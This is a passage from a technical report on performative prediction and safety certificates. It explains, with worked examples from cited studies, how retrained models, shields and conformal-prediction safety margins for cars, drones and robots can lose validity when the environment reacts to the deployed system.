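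The experiments used a penalty weight of only 0.1, in a version of the earlier grid world with one follower. In each round, the follower moved either 50% or 15% of the way from its old policy to its new response. The mixed scheme settled fastest in both cases, although it retrained only a third as often as repeated retraining. The choice of k and v made little difference within the ranges tested. Rank and colleagues measured how far each policy's visit frequencies were from the average of the last ten in the same run, which shows how quickly a scheme settles but not whether it settles on a good policy.

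### Two learners on one road

Several learners can disturb one another through the people they share. In Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, the data that learner i receives come from Dᵢ(θ¹, …, θⁿ), which depends on the models of all n learners. Navigation services, for example, jointly determine travel times. At a performatively stable equilibrium, every learner's model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. When each learner's loss depends only on its own model and data, retraining converges to a single such equilibrium if

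√( Σᵢ (εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)² ) < 1

The sensitivity εᵢ is the largest shift in learner i's data per unit of change in all the models taken together. If all n learners have the same ratio εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, that ratio must be below 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred learners.

Suppose two navigation services forecast the share of drivers who will take the country road, and the actual share is

1.2 − 0.7θ¹ − 0.7θ²

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. If both forecast 50%, both are right. Each service retrains by repeating the previous evening's share, and the first forecast is 45%:

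| Evening | Only one service retrains, the other stays at 50% | Both services retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 53.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| 4 | 51.7% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 48.8% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 50.8% | 76.9% |
| Eventually | 50% | Alternates between 0% and 100% |

One service multiplies its error by 0.7 each evening. Two services make the same correction to the same error, so together they overshoot and multiply it by 1.4. The formula of Narang and colleagues gives the same number. If both forecasts change by 0.1, the share changes by 0.14 and the straight-line distance between the old and new pairs of forecasts is 0.141. Each sensitivity is then 0.99, and the square root in the formula comes to 1.4.

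Whether the forecasts settle also depends on timing. If the services took turns, with one retraining each evening, the forecasts would settle at 50%. They would also settle if both services averaged all past evenings, with successive forecasts of 45%, 57%, 48.6%, 49.7% and 49.9%.

Farina and Perdomo generalise the second remedy. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, an equal mixture of all the rounds is approximately stable, regardless of how many learners there are or how people react. Each round contributes the combination of models that the learners used in it, so competing companies deploying the mixture afterwards would need a shared random draw to select the same round.

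As with a single learner, a stable equilibrium can be a bad outcome. A Nash equilibrium, in which each learner also accounts for its own effect on the data, would be better, but Narang and colleagues can guarantee finding one only under more restrictive conditions.

### From convergence to chaos

The two services end up in a regular cycle, which an observer could predict. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show that simple learning rules can also behave chaotically. Their example can describe investment funds that predict a price from economic indicators. Each fund's model pushes the price in the opposite direction to its prediction, with a strength that depends on the fund's capital, and L is the sum of these strengths. The funds update by exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the weight on each indicator by a factor that depends on the latest error.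 The step size η sets the size of these adjustments.

For any given L, the models converge to the stable point if the steps are small enough and some technical conditions hold. But for any fixed step size, the system is chaotic once L exceeds a level that Piliouras and Yu call the carrying capacity. Smaller steps therefore raise the number of funds the market can hold before it becomes chaotic, but they don't remove the limit.

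In their simulation there are two indicators. If all funds start with the same weight p on the first, it changes as follows:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ / (pₜ + (1 − pₜ) · exp(20η(1 + L)(pₜ − 0.7)))

The stable weight is 0.7. Near this value, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so the weight returns to 0.7 after a small disturbance only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48. With η = 0.05 and funds of strength 1, eight funds meet this condition and nine do not. Piliouras and Yu found chaotic behaviour at L = 14. Starting from 0.2, the weight goes to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, then 0.985 and never settles, and the funds' losses swing as well.

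The formula implies that the long-run average of p is exactly 0.7 even when the weight is chaotic, so a regulator who looked only at yearly averages would mistake a chaotic market for one at its stable point.

The theorem uses Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, under which the trajectories from some pairs of starting points repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. This does not guarantee that typical starting points behave this way. The evidence that typical ones do comes from the simulation, where the behaviour persisted when the funds estimated their errors from samples.

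### Several agents that act

When the learners are agents, each one changes the states that the others meet, and their policies may also change the rules of the game. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies a favourable case. In a potential game, when one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, a single function called the potential rises or falls by exactly as much as that agent's total reward. Agents that each pursue their own reward therefore all push the potential upwards.

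In the performative version, the rewards, the transitions and the potential all depend on the deployed joint policy. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with that policy. If they change only weakly, the equilibrium is also close to a Nash equilibrium. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a transition sensitivity of 0.001, the environment's reaction changes an agent's total reward, which is at most 10, by no more than 0.28 per unit of change in the joint policy.

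When every agent learns independently with ordinary policy gradient steps, the guarantee includes an error that more rounds do not remove. With natural policy gradients, which multiply the probability of each action by a factor that depends on its advantage, the error bound tends to zero. Even then, a small average error shows only that at least one of the deployed joint policies was nearly stable. Averaging the policies might not give a stable one, because deploying the average would produce a different game.

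In experiments on two simulated games, stronger reactions slowed learning. In one game, the environment had a certain probability of replacing each agent's action. When that probability reached 15%, the policies approached a region of stable equilibria but could keep oscillating inside it. Learning with natural gradients usually converged faster.

Without a potential, a mixture can be locally but not globally stable when there are several agents, even if the rules never change. This can again happen when Mandal turns the robbers of the survival chain into a second player whose reward is high when the courier fails. Local stability remains achievable for any number of agents and any reaction. Mandal's guarantee of global stability requires a potential game, and it leaves a gap that grows with the sensitivity of the potential.

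### What an observer has to know

These results require very different knowledge about the environment:

| Result | What an observer must know about the environment |
|---|---|
| Retraining settles despite memory | How strongly people respond to the model and to their own past |
| Delayed retraining of an agent settles | The same, plus whether its policies visit the states that matter |
| Several learners settle | How far each learner's data shift when any of the models change |
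| Learning does not become chaotic | The step sizes and combined influence of all learners |
| Agents in a potential game approach a stable equilibrium | That a potential exists under every joint policy, and how strongly the game reacts |
| A no-regret learner produces a stable mixture or sequence | Nothing about the reaction |

The operator can know some of this before deployment. It chooses the loss and its own step size. If all agents receive the same reward, as a company's own fleet might, that reward serves as the potential. In a financial market, the operator can roughly estimate the main funds' combined influence from their capital.

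The sensitivities are much harder to obtain. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity, and they advise treating their guarantees as conditional statements. Records from an earlier model used in the same population could provide an estimate if they cover enough periods to show how fast people react.

The result in the last row of the table avoids this problem, and each learner's guarantee holds whatever algorithms its competitors use. But the guarantee covers only how well the models fit the data that arrive. It does not limit how far the environment can move or how many accidents happen there.

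With several learners, a correct estimate can become wrong even if people react to predictions as they did before. A navigation service that measured its effect while its competitor's forecast stayed fixed would find a factor of 0.7 and conclude that retraining was safe. If the competitor then began to retrain every evening too, the factor would rise to 1.4, although the drivers' reactions hadn't changed.

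## What does a safety certificate guarantee once deployment has changed the environment?

A safety certificate can become outdated just as the navigation service's estimate did, and the certified agent may cause this by changing its environment. The proof behind the certificate remains valid for the environment it describes, but the agent may no longer be operating in that environment.

### The parts of a certificate

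One family of approaches, known since 2024 as guaranteed safe AI, builds a certificate from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. By this definition, the world model should include how pedestrians adapt to a self-driving car, because their adaptation is one of the car's effects. However, many guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that the transition probabilities never change in response to the agent.

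Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a safety guarantee for agents that use a shield, a program that restricts an agent's actions during training and afterwards. The guarantee is that the agent reaches an unsafe state with a probability of at most p. They model the environment as a table of transition probabilities, which the designers must already know wherever safety depends on them.

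The shield gives the agent a risk budget, which starts at p. Before each action a in a state s, the agent divides its current budget q among the possible next states, so that

Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s′) ≤ q

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and b(s′) is the budget the agent will have if it arrives in s′. No state may receive a budget below the risk that is unavoidable there. Under these rules, the total risk never exceeds p.

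Suppose a car reaches a crossing, and its shield lets it drive on only if the risk of a collision is at most 0.1%. If the car drives on, a pedestrian steps out 1% of the time, and one in ten of these cases ends in a collision. The risk is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%, so the shield lets the car drive on. If pedestrians then learn that the car brakes for them and step out 5% of the time, the risk rises to 0.5%. The original calculation was correct, but it used the old probability of a pedestrian stepping out.

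Let F(π, π′) be the probability that policy π′ fails in M(π), the environment that results from deploying π. If the operator collected its data while π₀ was in use, the certificate establishes

F(π₀, π) ≤ p

but the people around the agent need

F(π, π) ≤ p

Both lines have the same policy but different environments. A shield guarantees the first inequality for every policy it permits, including all those the agent tries during training. This is a strong result in a fixed environment, but if the environment reacts to the policy, the second inequality follows only for π₀.

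A safety mechanism that worked in the old environment can also become dangerous in the new one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a shield with a backup policy that takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that is too risky. Suppose a car's backup policy is to brake hard. If other drivers notice that the car rarely brakes sharply, they may follow it more closely, and hard braking will then cause more rear-end collisions than the model predicts.

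### How fast the guarantee weakens

The size of the possible damage depends on how far the transition probabilities move. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. At the crossing it is 0.04, because the chance that a pedestrian steps out rose from 1% to 5%. If deployment moves the transition probabilities by at most η in total variation for every state and action, the chance of failure within H steps satisfies

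F(π, π) ≤ F(π₀, π) + Hη

The proof runs the same policy in the old and new environments side by side.

1. Both copies start in the same state, and the policy picks the same action in both.
2. The two distributions of the next state agree on all but at most η of the probability. The two next states can therefore be drawn together in such a way that they differ with a probability of at most η.
3. As long as the copies agree, the same argument applies to the next step. Each step adds at most η to the chance that they have separated, so after H steps this chance is at most Hη.
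4. If the copies never separate, either both fail or neither does. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most Hη.

With a certified failure rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps and η = 0.0001, the guarantee weakens to 0.1% + 10% = 10.1%. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. For a certified rate of 0.1% over other numbers of steps, the results are:

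| Steps | Guaranteed limit on failure if η = 0.0001 | Largest η that keeps the limit at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.00009 |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 0.000009 |
| 10,000 | None | 0.0000009 |

The actual failure rate may be much lower than the bound, because the bound counts every change in the transition probabilities, including harmless and helpful ones. If pedestrians keep further away from the car after deployment, η is positive but collisions become rarer. But in the worst case, the bound is nearly exact. If every step gains a 0.0001 chance of leading straight to a collision, about 9.6% of 1,000-step runs end in failure.

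Engineers can bound the failure rate more tightly if they know which steps involve other people. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps includes at most five such steps and nothing else in the environment reacts. The failure rate can then rise by at most 5 × 0.0001, or 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%.

Small updates are also safer than large ones if the environment reacts smoothly, because the shift η is then at most a sensitivity times the size of the policy change. But a first deployment may replace human drivers altogether, which is a much larger change than updating an existing system. Although the bound is a theorem, the value 0.0001 is only an illustration, and none of the field studies described earlier measured η for an agent.

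Measuring such small shifts would take an enormous amount of data. Goodall and Belardinelli face a similar problem when they learn an unknown but fixed environment from experience, because *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) and other work on learned models show that small errors add up from step to step. If model errors may add at most x to the risk over H steps, Goodall and Belardinelli require every estimated distribution to be within x/H of the true one. Their theorem guarantees this once the agent has tried each action in each state on the order of

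(H/x)² · S

times, where S is the number of states. For ten states, 1,000 steps and x = 0.01, that is 100 billion times, before constant and logarithmic factors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but an operator checking for a reaction would also need the environment to stay still while it collected the data.

Allowing for statistical error does not solve the problem either. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a shield for a set of possible transition probabilities, which is determined from data and contains the true probabilities with high confidence. But if all the data come from before deployment, the set describes the old environment. More data make the set smaller, so a reaction to deployment is more likely to move the environment outside it. The paper assumes a fixed environment, so this last point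 is an inference from how the method works.

### Certificates based on past errors

Certificates based on conformal prediction need no table of transition probabilities. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to draw a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a car's developers have 1,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians. For each encounter, they find the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions, and they take the 901st smallest of these distances as the safety margin. The next pedestrian then has at least a 90% chance of staying within that margin of the predicted path.

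The guarantee requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the encounters is equally likely. But the car will use the margin to plan its route. If it gives pedestrians more room than before, they may walk differently, and then the old encounters would no longer be a fair sample of the new ones.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that cross an open area and avoid one another. They calibrated the margins once and then tested whether the other vehicles stayed inside the predicted regions:

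| | Two vehicles, one using margins | Three vehicles, all using margins |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted share of positions outside the region | 15% | 10% |
| Actual share | 0.3% | 40.4% |
| Runs with a collision, without margins | 43% | 35.2% |
| Runs with a collision, with margins | 0% | 2.3% |

With two vehicles, the margins were far too wide, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. With three, they left the predicted regions four times as often as the certificate allowed. The margins still prevented most collisions, so a certificate can fail while the system remains much safer than it would be without one.

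*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates one car and one pedestrian. A margin calibrated once was about 0.54, but the margin needed after the pedestrian reacted was about 0.78. The predicted region should have contained the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs, but it did so in almost none.

Power grids have a similar problem. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) considers a program that screens possible equipment failures to find those that would overload the grid. A model that needs little compute scores each failure, and the program skips the full calculation if the score is below a threshold calibrated on past cases. But the grid's controller helps determine the conditions in which the program works, so past cases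 generally don't represent the ones it now screens. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to past cases that have become more common, but they must know or estimate how much more common each has become, which is unknown here.

### Stable policies and safe policies

Retraining until the policy stops changing does not make it safe. The definition of a performatively stable policy that Mandal and colleagues use includes only reward. Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast or slowly along a pavement, whose users do not react to it, and the city permits collisions on at most 1% of trips:

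| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the delivery | 3 | 2 |
| Trips with a collision | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average reward with a penalty of 20 per collision | 2.6 | 1.98 |

Driving fast is stable, because retraining for reward produces it every time, and it is also optimal. But it causes twice as many collisions as the city allows. A penalty keeps the robot within that limit only if it is above about 53, because below that, driving fast still earns more than driving slowly.

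The alternative is to include the safety condition in the problem. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) defines a solution as a decision that produces an environment in which it is the best of the decisions that meet the condition. For a policy, this implies F(π, π) ≤ p, the inequality people need. If an operator always deploys the best policy that is safe in the latest environment, and this process settles, the final policy is safe in the environment it produces. This assumes that the operator measures the risk correctly and that the environment has finished reacting.

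The policies deployed along the way have no such guarantee. If πₜ is in use when the operator certifies πₜ₊₁, the certificate establishes F(πₜ, πₜ₊₁) ≤ p, but the public is exposed to F(πₜ₊₁, πₜ₊₁).

In *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, Yan and Cao (2023) study how to find the optimal model under constraints, which they say earlier work on performative prediction had neglected. Their algorithm's total constraint violation over n rounds grows at most in proportion to √n. Ignoring constant factors, this bound is 100 units after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 units after a million, so the bound on the average violation falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. A low average may be good enough for a spending limit, but the total matters more if the violations are injuries.

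### Recertifying after every deployment

An operator could respond to the shift by measuring the environment again after each deployment and issuing a new certificate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the reaction with a function T(r), the margin needed when the car uses margin r. A margin r is large enough if it is at least T(r). In the simplest form of recertification, the operator deploys the car with margin r, measures T(r) and uses the result as the next margin.

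Suppose that pedestrians stray less from their predicted paths when the car gives them more room, so that

T(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r

If the operator starts with a cautious margin of 2, the results are:

| Deployment | Margin in use | Margin needed | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | No |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.875 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.0625 | No |
| 5 | 1.0625 | 0.969 | Yes |
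| Limit | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The margins converge to 1, which is the margin needed when the car uses it. But along the way, every second margin deployed is too small. The margin of 0.5 was based on a measurement that was correct for a car with a margin of 2, and pedestrians behaved differently once the car came closer.

With a stronger reaction, T(r) = 2 − 1.2r, the process does not converge. Starting from 1, the margins run 1, 0.8, 1.04, 0.752 and 1.098, and each swing is 20% larger than the last. If margins cannot be negative, they eventually alternate between 0 and 2. A margin of about 0.91 would be stable, but recertification moves the margins away from it.

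In both examples, an operator that had kept the first margin would have stayed safe. The danger came from reducing the margin to match the latest measurement.

Pedestrians could instead take more risks around a car that gives them more room. With T(r) = 0.5 + 0.5r, margins that start below 1 rise towards it but are always too small, while margins that start above 1 are always large enough. With T(r) = 0.5 + r, pedestrians use up every extra metre the car gives them, so no margin is enough. These functions are all invented, and the shape of T for real pedestrians is unknown.

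As in the first example, the car pushed the simulated pedestrian off course, more strongly at close range, and the prediction ignored this effect. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues started with the largest margin and recertified in the simple way, the share of paths inside the predicted region fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin settled. A pedestrian who leaves the predicted region may be moving away from the car, so the drop does not mean that the car hit the pedestrian in those rounds.

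In the second simulation, one drone flew among five others, and simple recertification caused neither that collapse nor any collisions. The other drones had learned to fly among neighbours that avoid collisions, so a change in the first drone's margin hardly affected them. Simple recertification can therefore work well when the environment reacts only weakly to the new policy. A later section covers updates that account for this reaction before the new policy is deployed.

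Binny and Dixit also tested repeated calibration, moving the margin 80% or 90% of the way to its new value each time. In one two-vehicle version that also retrained the predictor, 16% of positions were outside the region after the first update, slightly more than the permitted 15%. The share then fell to between 3% and 6%. A three-vehicle version without retraining met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the regions began to change again when the researchers let it continue. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the process has settled.

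### What a pilot can show

One advantage of a pilot over a certificate based on old data is that it tests the agent in an environment that already contains the agent. But people may hardly react to a few new cars, even if they would react strongly to thousands.

Suppose a full fleet shifts the transition probabilities by 0.0001 and the shift is proportional to the number of cars. A pilot with 1% of the fleet then shifts them by 0.000001. Over 1,000 steps, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% in the pilot and to 10.1% in the full fleet. The operator would need about 23,000 trips with the reaction and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. In a smaller pilot, the operator would probably find no change.

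A proportional reaction is fairly easy to estimate, because the operator can multiply the result of a pilot with 1% of cars by 100. But if pedestrians change their habits only once a fifth of all cars reliably brake for them, pilots with 1%, 5% and 10% of cars will all show no change. A pilot can also exaggerate the reaction, for example if people step in front of an unfamiliar robot out of curiosity and soon lose interest.

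Simulations and models partly support the concern about scale. Binny and Dixit found that 0.3% of positions were outside the region when one vehicle used margins, and 40.4% when three did. The two cases also differed in the total number of vehicles and the permitted share, so the comparison is not clean. In the Piliouras and Yu market model described earlier, a market with eight funds returned to the stable point after a small disturbance, but a market with nine did not.

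Neither the search experiment nor the Wisconsin study described earlier varied how widely people used the system, so neither tested whether a small pilot can miss a large reaction. The claim that it can is an inference from theory and simulation, and the size of the error for real agents is unknown.

A better pilot would concentrate the cars in one town, so that people there meet as many of them as they would after a full launch. It would also have to last long enough for slow reactions to appear. Even then, it would miss reactions that depend on the national total. Thieves, for example, may not study a delivery robot's weaknesses until there are enough robots to make it worthwhile.

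The operator could also launch the full fleet and monitor it, but small shifts are hard to detect quickly. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests certificates for models that answer only when they are sufficiently likely to be right. Its formal guarantees apply only to the distribution used for certification. When the inputs stayed the same but the correct outcomes shifted by 2.5%, monitoring detected the shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. After a 5% shift, new data restored the precision of the answers to 91.3%, but the model answered only about half as many cases as before. After a 10% shift, it stopped answering. Deployment did not cause these shifts, but reactions to deployment can cause the same kind of shift. For example, pedestrians might behave differently at a crossing that looks the same to the car's cameras.

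### Properties that do not depend on other people

Many certificates remain valid however people react, because they concern only the system. Engineers can prove that a program never crashes on any input, that a car's controller never requests more than 30 km/h, or that a medical pump never delivers more than 5 mg an hour. If the hardware works as described, these properties hold in every environment, so a difference between M(π₀) and M(π) does not affect them.

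Some guarantees that depend on other people's behaviour also hold when those people react to the system, provided that the model is built on worst-case assumptions. Goodall and Belardinelli note that designers of classical shields often make pessimistic assumptions about the environment. Suppose a car travels at 8 metres per second and can stop within one second, over 4 metres. If nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second, the car cannot hit anyone who starts that second more than 7 metres ahead or more than 3 metres to the side of its path. A car that brakes as soon as somebody comes closer than that will stop before it can hit them, ignoring any delay before it brakes. If pedestrians learn to step out more often, the car will stop more often, but the guarantee still holds.

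A car that protects against every movement its model allows other people to make might barely move on a busy street, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call such control overly conservative. The guarantee also depends on the maximum speed assumed for other people. If the car's frequent stops encourage people to ride electric scooters across its path at 7 metres per second, faster than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer applies.

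The properties that are easiest to prove may also differ from the ones people care about. Limiting a drug pump to 5 mg an hour protects a patient only if that dose is safe for them, which may depend on how often a nurse checks on them. If nurses check less often because they trust the certified pump, patients could be harmed even though the pump never exceeds its limit.

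## Can a certificate be made to cover the reaction it provokes?

Since late 2025, several research groups have tried to build certificates that stay valid when the environment reacts to the certified agent. Most work on robots that move among people or other robots, and they use conformal prediction to turn past prediction errors into a safety margin. One method recalibrates the margin until it stops changing, and its guarantee holds only from then on. Another makes each new margin wide enough for the largest reaction the update could cause. This protects people after every update, but the operator has to know how strongly they can react.

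### Conformal prediction in a small case

Suppose that a car's developers have recorded nine encounters with pedestrians. The largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each encounter was, in metres:

0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.38, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.60

If a tenth encounter is exchangeable with these nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has a 10% chance of being the largest, and so a 90% chance of being at most 0.60 metres. A car that keeps an extra 0.60 metres away from the predicted path therefore allows for the pedestrian's actual path nine times out of ten. This holds however pedestrians move and however bad the predictor is, because a worse predictor produces larger errors and so a wider margin.

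The 90% is an average over all the sets of nine encounters that the developers might have recorded. With only nine encounters, there is a 13% chance that the margin covers fewer than 80% of future encounters. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guard against an unlucky set by setting the margin to a larger recorded error. With 1,000 recorded encounters, they would use the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. The developers can then be 95% confident that the margin covers at least 90% of future encounters.

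As explained earlier, this argument fails once the car uses the new margin, because the old encounters may no longer represent the new ones.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, a follow-up by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), contains an extreme example that involves no people. A controller has to keep a quantity x, say the distance to a wall, from falling below zero. Under its model, a control input u changes x at the rate u. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the input works in the opposite direction. The old controller always used u = −0.3, which moved the system away from the wall, and every run was safe. In 90% of these runs, the predicted and true rates never differed by more than 1.34.

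A new controller that allows for an error of 1.34 chooses a large positive input because its model predicts that this leads away from the wall, but in every run it leads into the wall. The 1.34 figure was correct for the old inputs, but the error is about twice as large with the new ones.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit respond to this problem by repeating the calibration. Their procedure has four steps:

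1. Deploy the vehicle with the current margin r and record how the others move.
2. Calculate the margin q that conformal prediction gives for the new records.
3. Move part of the way to it, so that the next margin is (1 − w)r + wq, where w is between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until the margin hardly changes.

They do this separately for each of ten time steps into the future.

Binny and Dixit's convergence theorem uses two sensitivities. The first is the largest change in the margin per unit of shift in how the vehicles move, with the shift measured by the earth mover's distance. The second is the largest such shift per unit of change in the margin. If the product of the two is below 1, recalibration without smoothing converges to a single stable margin from any starting point. This follows from the same fixed-point theorem that covers repeated retraining. The idea is adapted from Perdomo and colleagues,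 with the product corresponding to εβ/γ and the stable margin to a performatively stable model.

Binny and Dixit argue that the margin's sensitivity to the data is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This is true if a reaction changes every error only slightly, but not if a few people change their behaviour a lot. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres in 90.1% of encounters and 2 metres in the rest, so the margin that covers 90% of encounters is 0.5 metres. If pedestrians become less predictable and the error rises to 2 metres in another 0.2% of encounters, the average error rises by only 0.003 metres, but the margin rises to 2 metres. That increase of 1.5 metres is 500 times the increase in the average error, so the sensitivity is at least 500.

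The smoothing in step 3 helps when margins overshoot. In the earlier example, a car with margin r needed a margin of T(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r, and simple recertification from 2 metres made every second margin too small. If the operator moves only halfway to the newly calculated margin each time (w = 0.5), the margins are 2, 1.25, 1.06 and 1.02 metres, and all of them are large enough. But with w = 0.8, one of the values that Binny and Dixit used, the first update gives a margin of 0.8 metres, and the car then needs 1.1.

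Their own two-vehicle simulation shows a similar dip. In the version that recalibrates the margins but does not retrain the predictor, the results by round were:

| Round | Positions outside the region (15% permitted) | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 6.5% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 2.5% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |

A run was successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. The margins in round 1 were too wide, so the procedure narrowed them, and collisions came back in round 2. The method guarantees nothing until it converges, and other road users would be exposed to the earlier rounds.

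Repeated calibration still ended with a better result than calibrating once with the same total amount of data. Calibrating once gave a success rate of 90.5%, compared with 96.5% for repeated calibration and 97% for repeated calibration that also retrained the predictor. Calibrating once caused no collisions, so the gain came from efficiency. The wide margins from one-time calibration made the vehicle stray about twice as far from its planned path.

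With three vehicles, one-time calibration erred in the other direction:

| | Calibrated once | Calibrated repeatedly | Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions outside the region (10% permitted) | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Runs with a collision | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Successful runs | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

Recalibration alone removed almost three quarters of the misses, but the share that remained was still slightly above the permitted level, and the success rate did not rise. The changes that resumed after its stopping rule was met were larger with less smoothing, and Binny and Dixit conclude that its fixed point is unstable. If so, the product of the two sensitivities was not below 1 in this simulation. If it had been, the margins would have stayed close to the fixed point, apart from sampling error.

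### Widening the margin before the update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for safety after every update. They achieve it by working out how much a new margin could alter the pedestrian's path before the car uses it. Let r be the current margin, q the margin the car turned out to need while using r, and r′ the next margin.

1. Changing the margin from r to r′ changes the car's planned controls by at most L · |r′ − r|.
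2. Changing the controls by one unit moves the pedestrian by at most a distance B at any time during the encounter.
3. Every prediction error therefore grows by at most κ · |r′ − r|, where κ = B · L is the gain.
4. The new margin is large enough if it covers both the measured errors and this growth:

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|

The new margin appears on both sides because it determines the car's behaviour, which determines how far the pedestrian's behaviour can change. The smallest solution is

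r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r and κ < 1

In the example with T(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r, a car with a margin of 2 metres needs a margin of 0.5 metres. The needed margin changes by 0.5 metres for each metre of change in the deployed margin, so κ = 0.5. The rule gives a margin of (0.5 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 1.0 metres, which is exactly what a car deployed with that margin needs.

The result depends on the operator's value for κ:

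| Value of κ that the operator uses | Next margin | Margin needed | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple recertification) | 0.50 | 1.25 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.10 | No |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 | Yes |

The certificate is wrong if the operator underestimates κ. An overestimate makes the margin shrink more slowly than it could, which wastes time.

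The rule also works when pedestrians take more risks around a cautious car. If T(r) = 0.5 + 0.5r, a car with a margin of 0.5 needs 0.75. The rule gives a new margin of (0.75 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.0 in one step, which is enough.

Sometimes no margin satisfies the condition. Suppose the car needs a larger margin than it has (q > r) and κ is at least 1. Reducing the margin can't help, because the next margin has to be at least q. Increasing it by one metre may increase the need by a metre or more, so we can never use the rule to show that the shortfall has closed. This happens with the earlier pedestrians, who used up every extra metre the car gave them. For them T(r) = 0.5 + r, so the margin is always half a metre too small.

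Even when κ is above 1, the rule can safely reduce a margin that is already large enough. With T(r) = 2 − 1.2r, where simple recertification never settled, the rule reduces the margin from 1 to (0.8 + 1.2)/2.2 = 0.91, which is the stable margin. A safe starting margin is therefore valuable, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the operator has one.

Safe updates do not always settle. The proof of convergence requires κ to be below 1/3 because widening a margin can overshoot, multiplying its distance from the stable margin by up to 2κ/(1 − κ). This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3, and with κ = 0.5 it is 2. In the first example, a car that starts with a margin of 0.5 needs 1.25, but the rule widens the margin to 2, which is twice as far from the stable margin of 1. The next update takes it to 1.

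The statistical guarantee also covers only one update at a time. At 95% confidence, each update has up to a 5% chance of relying on unrepresentative records, and over 20 updates these chances can add up to 100%. To be 95% confident in all 20, the operator would need 99.75% confidence in each. With 1,000 records, that means using the 955th smallest error instead of the 939th, which is a small change.

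### Cars, drones and teams of robots

In the car and pedestrian simulation, the rule started with the widest permitted margin and narrowed it until it settled near 0.78. The predicted region contained the pedestrian's whole path at the target rate of 90% in every round, including the early rounds where simple recertification had failed. The car's route also improved.

In the drone simulation, the first margin was 8 metres, but measurements showed that only about 1.31 metres were needed. With κ = 0.6, the rule set the next margin at (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after five updates the margin was 1.02 metres. The drone's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The margins settled even though κ was well above the limit of 1/3 in the convergence proof, which suggests that the proof's condition is stricter than necessary. No method caused a collision, so the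 study shows that the rule can improve performance but not that it prevents accidents.

The drone study also weakens its formal guarantee by calculating a separate 90% margin for each of the five other drones and using the largest. Each drone then stays within that margin in at least 90% of runs, but different drones could exceed it in different runs. In the worst case, all five would stay within it in only 50% of runs. Calibrating on the largest error of any drone in each run would avoid this.

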